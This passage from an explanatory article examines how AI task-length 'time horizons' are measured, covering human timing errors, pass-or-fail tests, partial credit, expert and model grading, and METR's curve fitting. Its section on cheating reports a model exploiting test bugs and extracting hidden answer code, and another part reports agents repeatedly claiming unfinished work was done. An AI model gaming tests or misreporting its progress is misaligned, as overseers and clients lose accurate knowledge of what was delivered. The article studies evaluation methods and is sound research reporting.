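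He also objects to hourly pay, because people who work slowly earn more. The bonuses partly offset this. Each person who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on the task, and the fastest received a further bonus at the full rate. For example, someone might earn $80 an hour on a task that takes people ten hours on average. If she is the fastest and finishes in eight hours, she earns $640 for her time and $1,200 in bonuses, a total of $1,840. If she takes twelve hours and somebody else is faster, she earns $960 and a $400 bonus, a total of $1,360. But once she is sure that she won't be the fastest, each extra hour earns her another $80, so the scheme rewards speed mainly in people who think they can win.

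Kwa's METR note responds to several of the concerns Witkin raises, though it doesn't mention Witkin. Kwa describes the people METR timed as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. He estimates that different conventions for human times could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, and thinks it mattered most to apply one convention consistently. When METR added random errors to the human times as a check, the results changed little.

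That defence works better for the speed of progress than for what a model can do at a given time. If METR's engineers were all 30% faster than typical professionals, every task length would be too short by the same proportion. A comparison between two models would still hold, but a statement that one of them can do four hours of professional work would not. Witkin's criticism is therefore most damaging to statements about what a model can do, which a generality claim depends on.

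*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong from 29 November 2026, estimated the size of these errors. METR's calculation treats each human time as exactly known. The reanalysis instead allowed for failed attempts, averages based on only a few people and tasks whose times were guesses, and calculated how the resulting uncertainty affected the models' time horizons. AI wrote practically all of the code, which is public.

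Counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's January 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, so a correction of that size would raise it to between about 410 and 470 minutes. Leaving out failed attempts therefore makes models look weaker than they are, whereas the shortcomings of test tasks described earlier make them look stronger.

Random errors in the human times mattered less. Including them widened the margins of error around the horizons by only 14%, because METR's overestimates for some tasks tend to cancel out its underestimates for others. A systematic error shifts every task's time in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel out. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would put the horizon anywhere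 from about 2.3 hours to about 12 hours.

Timing more people would reduce only the random part of the error. If skilled people's times typically differ by a factor of 2.3, the average of n attempts is typically off by a factor of 2.3^(1/√n), or about 1.6 for three attempts and 1.3 for twelve. For the billing system, going from three to twelve attempts would raise the cost from $48,000 to $192,000. If all twelve people came from the same unusually fast group, the estimated time would still be too low.

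The doubling time, or how long the best models' time horizon takes to double, was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. To see why, suppose the horizon rises from 15 minutes to 4 hours in two years, a 16-fold increase, or four doublings of six months each. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR thought, the horizon rises from 34.5 minutes to 9.2 hours, which is still a 16-fold increase.

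An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to more skilled people, though the available data could not test this. More skilled people would finish the hard tasks faster than the people who did the easy ones, so the hard tasks would appear too short. Suppose that the 15-minute tasks in the example were timed correctly, but the four-hour tasks would have taken the people who did the 15-minute tasks eight hours. The horizon would then have risen 32-fold, or five doublings, each taking 4.8 months instead of six. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

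Kwa argues in the METR note that even errors of this kind would have little effect on the long-run trend, because METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. A twofold error between the shortest and longest tasks would add one more doubling and shorten the doubling time by about 7%. In the two-year example, the same error shortens it by 20%. Kwa therefore passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured times and the estimates could be consistently too high or too low.

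## How a long piece of work is scored

Once evaluators have built a task and timed people on it, they need a rule for scoring attempts. Suppose an AI agent replaces the retailer's billing system. It copies the customer records, converts the price lists, imports the old invoices and rewrites the billing code, but the new system charges the wrong tax on refunds. A program that tests a refund would fail the whole attempt. A scheme with points for each of five stages might award 0.8. An accountant who compared the result with a human programmer's version would probably prefer the human's, while a second AI model comparing the two might overlook the refunds.

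Evaluators use all four methods, and the choice between them can affect a result as much as the choice of model.

### Testing the final result

A pass-or-fail test needs only the finished work and a program that checks it. It gives a score of 1 or 0, is easy to repeat and usually produces the same score each time. But the program checks only what its author thought to check.

In METR's August 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate fell from 38% on the tests to zero under human review. The study covered 18 issues, 15 from a large JavaScript library and three from a Python testing tool. The maintainers had originally spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each, or 1.3 hours on average. The model couldn't see the tests, and METR excluded runs in which it had found the human solution online.

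The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem: code that didn't do its main job, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors, and other weaknesses in the code. All 15 attempts they reviewed had at least three of these problems. Four attempts had passed the automatic tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting errors, and one still didn't do what the issue asked.

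METR's reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an attempt usable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the issues. Repairing one of those four attempts could therefore be much quicker than starting again, so a score of 0% understates how much the model helped, even though 38% overstates how much finished work it delivered. The repair times are rough guesses based on comparing the model's code with the human solution. Both projects also have strict standards, so the same code might have been good enough elsewhere.

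In March, METR (2026) published a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automatic tests. Four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 issues. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points, so part of it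 came from how strict the maintainers were.

These results look better for the models than those of the earlier study, but the jobs were much smaller. The human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. The models also had only one attempt each, whereas a programmer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that models can't meet the maintainers' standards. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

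Automatic tests can also reject good work, but METR found little sign of this. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid change for only one of 27 issues. The tests mostly erred by being too lenient, and someone writing tests for a month-long project could overlook many more requirements.

### When a model cheats

A model can also pass a test without doing the work. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

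METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people then review them. The reviewers still have to decide how to count a run in which the model cheated. In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. Three succeed honestly, three fail and four involve cheating. The model's success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if evaluators discard those four runs.

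For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same choice produced very different time horizons.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The horizon could therefore be little more than a working day or almost seven working weeks. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the disputed runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

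Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a claim about delivered work, because the model didn't do what the task asked. But it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often models cheat, so rewording them could change the time horizon.

METR instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol using benchmark results that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, but METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

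### Giving points for parts of the work

Partial credit requires a list of the parts of a task, a way to check each one and a weight for each. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the set of 46 terminal tasks introduced earlier, calculates a task's score as

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where each r is the score for one part, from 0 to 1, and each w is its weight. Some checks are yes-or-no, such as whether a service responds. Others give a fraction, such as how close a reproduced result comes to the published one. The weights are equal by default, but Li and colleagues sometimes give the final goal more.

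In the billing example, the agent completes four stages and fails the fifth, a check that every invoice and refund is correct, so the retailer can't safely use the system. With equal weights, the agent still scores 4/5, or 0.8. If the final check counts as much as the other four stages combined, the score drops to 4/8, or 0.5.

Partial credit is most useful when a test is too hard for most models to finish. In the original benchmark, 17 models had 90 minutes for each task, and Li and colleagues counted a task as complete if R reached 0.95. Only 50 of the 782 runs (6.4%) reached that score. Another 241 scored below 0.05, and the remaining 491 (62.8%) scored in between. Kimi K2.6, for instance, completed no tasks but scored at least 0.75 on five of them, with a best score of 0.94. Pass-or-fail scoring would have given it the same result as a model that made no progress.

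Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, corrected faults in the original tasks, added 31 for a total of 77, and raised the time limit to three hours. They tested 15 models and checked each run's score every 30 minutes. In 30 of the new tasks, the agent has to reconstruct a program from its behaviour. In one, the agent sees how a program summarises laser scans under six sets of conditions, then has to write a program that does the same. The grader tests the agent's program on three sets of conditions the agent hasn't seen.

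The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a mean score of 0.69. It scored at least 0.95 on 37 of the 77 tasks (48.1%) and got a perfect score on 33 (42.9%). Those perfect scores account for 33 of its roughly 53 points, so almost 40% of its points came from tasks it hadn't fully completed.

The difference was even larger on the reconstruction tasks, where the average score across all models was 0.653 with partial credit but 0.221 with pass-or-fail scoring. Li and colleagues rightly argue that pass-or-fail scoring hides hours of useful progress, but partial credit can mislead in the opposite direction. Someone who saw only the score of 0.653 might conclude that the models had reconstructed about two-thirds of the programs.

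Giving points for each completed step overstates how much an AI has delivered when the work is valuable only if finished. An AI that earns half the points on each of ten projects has the same average as one that finishes five and scores zero on the rest, but the first may have produced nothing a client can use. The score also doesn't show how long the work would take to fix. An attempt that scores 0.9 may need a five-minute correction, or it may contain an early mistake that requires redoing most of the work.

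The last points can also be the hardest to earn. There were 24 tasks, out of 77, that no model completed, and half of these involved finding and repairing faults in an analysis program. Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was sustained debugging and repair rather than one missing final step.

The test also gives agents help that a real client might not. When an agent says it has finished, the test software checks the work and makes the agent continue if the work is wrong. Across the models, 92% of these claims came in runs that never passed. GPT-6 Astra typically first said it had finished after seven minutes, and on tasks it never completed, it said so an average of 24 times. A client who accepted the first claim would often have received unfinished work. The client would also have paid for the tasks a model never completed, which accounted for 83% to 99% of its running costs.

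### What the checkpoints add

The half-hourly checks show whether an agent is still making progress. Average scores rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 by the end, and 42% of the completed tasks reached the 0.95 threshold after the first hour. A shorter limit would have understated what some models could do, particularly those that took longer over each step. With a one-hour limit, Hunyuan hy4 would have come ninth instead of fourth. Tencent makes that model and employs several of the researchers who built the benchmark, though the longer limit helped other slow models too.

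A completion rate depends on more than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol completed seven of the 46 original tasks in the first version and 14 of a nearly identical set of 47 in the second. The model has the same name in both papers, but in the second it had twice as long and worked on corrected tasks. The results don't show how much each change contributed.

Checkpoints can also show that an agent has damaged its own work. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score after 30 or 60 minutes. These runs were mainly games and puzzles, in which later moves could spoil an earlier position. The benchmark scores each attempt on its final state, so the agent loses those points. A scheme that let agents keep points for completed steps would hide the damage.

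Some open-ended work can be scored without a list of steps because its result is a quantity. In METR's NanoGPT speedrun study, the researchers measured how much each model sped up training relative to the money it spent. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but careful checks showed that their gains were random noise. This method gives credit for small improvements even when the job is unfinished, but it works only if one number captures the project's goal, so it would suit a search for faster code better than an audit.

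### Comparing the work with an expert's

Evaluators can avoid writing a complete list of requirements by asking an expert which of two pieces of work is better. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used this method in *GDPval* to test models from OpenAI and several competitors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, presentation or report.

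For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled work by people and models. The main result is the percentage of comparisons in which they judged the model's work to be at least as good as the human's. Experts can assess structure, relevance and style, which are hard to check with a test program, and can recognise a good solution that nobody had anticipated.

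Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so the total comes to about a working year of grading for each model, unless the experts ranked several models' work together.

The paper gives an average task length of seven hours, but its summary statistics put the average at 8.6 hours for the full set and 9.5 for the public subset. A few very long tasks raise these averages. The median is four hours in the full set and five in the public subset, and three-quarters of the tasks in the full set take eight hours or less. The longest task takes 605 hours, or about 15 working weeks. All these times are the experts' own estimates, which other professionals checked.

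Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best in 2025, with 47.6% of its work judged as good as the expert's or better. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this figure doesn't describe current models. The models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse as tasks got longer. This decline is more relevant to long projects than the overall average, which comes mostly from tasks of a day or less.

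GDPval tasks also come with precise instructions, and the model can't ask questions or revise its work in response to feedback. To test the effect of those instructions, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on this version because it struggled to work out the missing context.

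The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two graders choosing between two files at random would agree about half the time, so the experts shared some standards but often disagreed. Averaging many judgements wouldn't remove a preference that most graders share. Presentation seems to have mattered, because telling GPT-5 to check the content and layout of its files more carefully raised its win rate by five percentage points. The grading also wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

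A comparison also doesn't show whether the losing work was usable. When another group of experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work. A win doesn't show that the model's work was usable either, because the human's work may have been poor.

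Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save. In their simplest scenario, an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. If the model takes M minutes, the review R minutes and the human work H minutes, and the model's win rate is w, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H.

For GPT-5, this comes to about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, compared with 404 for an expert working alone. So GPT-5, which beat experts 39% of the time, would save them only about 11% of their time. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, experts would have taken longer than working alone.

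Review time would be an even bigger obstacle for month-long projects. The 109 minutes of review are 27% of the 404 minutes the human work took. If that ratio held for the 160-hour billing project, each comparison would take about 43 hours, and nine would take about 390. At $100 an hour, grading one model on one project would cost about $39,000. Evaluators would also need a finished human version for comparison.

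### Asking another model to grade

A model judge can replace the expert and make grading much faster and cheaper. It receives the request, the competing work and usually a scoring guide, and returns a score or a preference. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare AI systems' work on GDPval tasks with expert work. The researchers hid who had produced each piece and balanced the order in which the pieces appeared. They counted a win or a tie for the AI system as a success, as GDPval's headline results do. They gave the scoring guide to the judge but not to the AI system doing the task.

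The researchers also checked whether different judges gave the same verdict. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini agreed with one another 72.3% to 77.2% of the time, depending on the pair, which is slightly higher than the 71% agreement among GDPval's experts. This doesn't mean that the models are better judges, because all three could miss the same error, such as the wrong tax on refunds in the billing example.

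Comparing a model judge with experts is more informative. The grading model that Patwardhan and colleagues trained for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five points less than the experts agreed with each other. That may be good enough to compare versions of a model during development. But if the judge consistently favours a certain style, grading more tasks won't correct that bias. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend expert grading where possible and don't provide automatic results for every task in the public subset.

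Model judges may be weaker on tasks that call for more judgement. In the tests Newsroom America described, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They may also favour work like their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), whom Patwardhan and colleagues cite, found that language models recognise and prefer their own writing.

Better model judges would create a further problem for evaluators. METR points out that developers could use reliable model judges to train AI on work that no program can check. This could make models more useful, but a model trained to satisfy a judge would probably score well with that judge even where an expert would find its work lacking. Evaluators would then need a different judge, or people, to score the test.

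The 66% agreement also comes from tasks with a median length of five hours. To find out whether a model judge is equally reliable on 160-hour projects, evaluators would need experts to grade some of those projects, which would take perhaps 43 hours per comparison.

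## How a time horizon is calculated

METR calculates a model's time horizon by relating the model's pass-or-fail results to the time people need for each task. In principle, this makes the time horizon less dependent on the mix of tasks than an average score would be. Doubling the number of one-minute tasks would raise a strong model's average score, but it should hardly change the task length at which the model fails as often as it succeeds.

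Most of the human times in TH1.1 come from timed attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate instead, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data.

METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose the software that gives the model its tools and to fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model several times on every task in the main suite. METR says these runs could in theory finish in about a day. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, however, because the testing software breaks, some tasks need repair and staff have to check for cheating.

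### The curve

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, along an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted probability that the model succeeds at a task, t is the task length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β (beta) is a positive number that sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, t/h is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so p is 1/2.

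Under the formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal (h/t)^β, where h is the horizon and t is the task length. Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds by 2^β, whether the increase is from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. With β = 1, the odds are even at the horizon, 1 to 2 on tasks twice as long, and 1 to 4 on tasks four times as long.

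Two models with the same horizon can behave quite differently. In this invented example, both have a 50% horizon of two hours, but their slopes differ.

| Task length | Success with β = 1 | Success with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 20% |

The model with the steeper curve is the better choice for someone who wants reliable help with short jobs, while the other is better for someone who can tolerate many failures to get an occasional success on a long job.

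To find the horizon for another success rate, METR turns the formula round:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

When p is 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4. The model with β = 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of a quarter of two hours, or 30 minutes. For the model with β = 0.5, the quarter is squared, so the 80% horizon is a sixteenth of two hours, or 7.5 minutes.

The same formula gives a 99% horizon of 73 seconds for the steeper model and less than one second for the flatter one. No suite could check the second figure, because nobody can write a meaningful task that takes a person under a second. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

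### Fitting the curve to the results

METR looks for the values of h and β that make the model's actual results most probable. For each task it compares the observed success rate, S, with the curve's prediction, p, and calculates

w × [S × ln p + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)],

where ln is the natural logarithm and w is the task's weight. It adds these up over all the tasks and picks the h and β with the highest total. Each model gets its own h and β, so one model's results don't affect another's.

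Suppose a model passes a task in six of eight runs, so S is 0.75. A curve that predicts 75% scores −0.56 for that task before weighting, and one that predicts 50% scores −0.69. A curve that predicts 99% scores −1.16, even though 99% and 51% are equally far from 75%. Because the fit penalizes confident mistakes heavily, a few surprising failures on easy tasks can change the whole curve.

METR's tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, with between one and 20 tasks in each. A model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so 16 similar tasks provide less information than 16 unrelated ones. METR therefore gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4 and the family has a total weight of 4, compared with 1 for a task that is the only one in its family. This is a compromise between weighting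 every task equally, which would give the family of 16 a total weight of 16, and weighting every family equally.

### What succeeding half the time looks like

A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR's results lie between the two. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

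Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If the curve's probability applied separately to each run, about 60% of system-task pairs should have had the same outcome on every run. The actual figure was 83%. Failure usually reflects something about the particular task, so an agent that has failed at a two-hour task will often fail at it again.

Running a model 20 times on each task instead of eight would measure its success rate on those tasks more precisely, but the estimated time horizon would still depend on which tasks METR happened to include.

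METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap to estimate how much the horizon might have differed with another sample of tasks. The procedure draws task families at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family and runs within each task the same way, then recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the confidence interval. These intervals often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. They don't account for errors in the human times or the possibility that the logistic curve has the wrong shape.

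### Results from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The time horizons of leading models have risen from minutes to most of two working days. The table separates results from before and after 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in the fit.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the correction** | | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
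| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| **After the correction** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | charted May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

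The earlier figures come from METR's release of TH1.1 in January 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, is missing because its result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

The mistake was a penalty left over in METR's software, which subtracted β² from the total it was maximising and so favoured flatter curves than the data supported. Statisticians often add such penalties to avoid fitting noise, but METR had not intended this one to affect the results. For a strong model, most of the data lie where success is well above 50%, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. Removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

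A full 20% correction would lower Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 5.3 hours to 4.3. In the table, Opus 4.6's horizon is 2.3 times as long as Opus 4.5's, but it could be up to 2.8 times as long if both were calculated with the corrected method.

Changing the tasks has a larger effect than this. When METR replaced its original suite with TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models were the same. Most of these changes came from the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a small part came from the move to new testing software.

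### How fast the horizon doubles

To estimate the rate of progress, METR takes the models that had the longest horizon when they came out, plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. Two models are enough for a rough estimate. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about 91-fold in a little over 32 months. That is 6.5 doublings, or one every five months. METR's line uses all the leading models in between and gives a somewhat shorter doubling time.

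| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year at the TH1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original results for models before 2023) | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The forecast depends heavily on the trend's starting date, as the last column shows. The horizon would grow less than fourfold in a year if the trend since 2019 continued, but 17-fold if the trend since 2024 did. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. METR gives no interval for the period since 2024, which has fewer models to fit.

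Changing the task suite also steepened the trend line, because the new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and says it chose them without rigid selection criteria. All these doubling times predate the March correction, which would lengthen them slightly because it lowered recent horizons more than early ones.

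METR's original estimate of the doubling time, from March 2025, was about seven months. The TH1.1 trend since 2023 has a doubling time close to four months. Press accounts sometimes confuse the two figures. Newsroom America, for example, attributes a doubling time of four months to the original plot.

The exponential shape is a finding rather than an assumption, because METR doesn't use release dates when it calculates a model's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR uses the dates only when it plots the results.

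### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If a model solves nearly every task, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long.

Only five of TH1.1's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Even Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours was based on few tasks. The upper end of that estimate's interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of any task in the suite, so it comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

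METR reported Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least 16 hours" and added a notice to its dashboard that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The wording is slightly misleading, because the figure reflects where METR stopped trusting its estimates. The interval starts at 8.5 hours, so the data don't rule out a horizon shorter than 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described the model as having completed some tasks that take people roughly 16 hours. That is a weaker claim than a 16-hour horizon, because a model can complete some tasks of a given length while failing most of them.

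Saturation makes the numbers harder to use, as a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of METR shows. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being under 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being over 40. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her software forecasts much too conservative and warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. The interval for Opus 4.6 includes the whole range from 15 to 40 hours, so the measurement couldn't show whether the model had already passed her prediction for December.

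METR's own checks show that a few tasks can change the result substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five of its RE-Bench research tasks. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run at two of these tasks, which involved repairing a network with scrambled embeddings and training a small chat model. Opus 4.5 had succeeded at the first in half its runs and never at the second.

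Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. The estimate could still be unstable. Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at optimisation, which RE-Bench tests, and a suite with more long tasks of other kinds might have given it a shorter horizon.

### Why easy tasks matter too

Very short tasks can also distort the horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on them, but models occasionally fail at tasks that should be trivial. The fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong, so these failures flatten the curve. For a strong model, this moves the 50% point to a longer task length.

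In a test, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

METR then tried about a dozen other ways of relating success to task length. One multiplied every prediction by 0.995, to allow for a small chance of failure even on the easiest tasks. Another gave all models the same slope. Others replaced the logistic formula, for example with a curve from survival analysis or a simple moving average. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

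METR compared the alternatives by hiding one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and checking how well it predicted the hidden results. The logistic curve with a common slope did best. Estimating a separate slope for every model apparently adds more noise than information. METR regards the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and most alternatives gave estimates within the existing intervals.

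These checks bear on Marcus's objection to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that models had exhausted the suite only at an arbitrary 50% standard, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon, and TH1.1 has many tasks both shorter and longer than its 80% horizon. The 80% standard is also more useful for deciding whether to hand over work without checking it closely. But even with enough tasks near the 80% horizon, that horizon is more sensitive to the choice of curve, so its exact value deserves no more trust than that of the 50% horizon.

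### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to five hours. The logistic curve is likewise based on the assumption that a tenfold increase in human time always makes tasks harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 AI systems.

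They replaced METR's straight-line relation with

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × f(t),

where a is the system's ability, b is a slope that all systems share, and f(t) is the difficulty of a task that takes a person time t. In METR's version f(t) is simply the logarithm of t. Nguyen and Fithian let f be a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer. The data could then decide where difficulty rises quickly and where it hardly rises at all.

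The fuller model draws on item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of pupils from the same set of answers. It allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, and tasks from one family to be harder or easier as a group. It also accounts for how repeated runs on one task tend to have the same outcome, so it doesn't treat eight successes on one task as eight independent pieces of evidence.

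The resulting difficulty curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore required a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

To check that the bend wasn't a result of fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Their models beat the common-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures of prediction quality they used, although for most individual AI systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. For some of these, the new horizon lay outside METR's 95% interval.

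The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the reanalysis barely changes Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. It mainly affects the account of earlier progress, because part of the increase from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet came on the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in time horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their ability scores, which have no unit, to fit METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own revised horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong, which would make it more reliable for comparing models than for judging how long a task a model can do.

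The reanalysis takes METR's human times as given and assumes that the tasks represent real software work. It could find a bend in the relation between time and difficulty, but it couldn't show whether the bend is typical of tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes or specific to the ones METR chose.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR extended its measurements to longer tasks (TH2) in results that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the added tasks are estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite.

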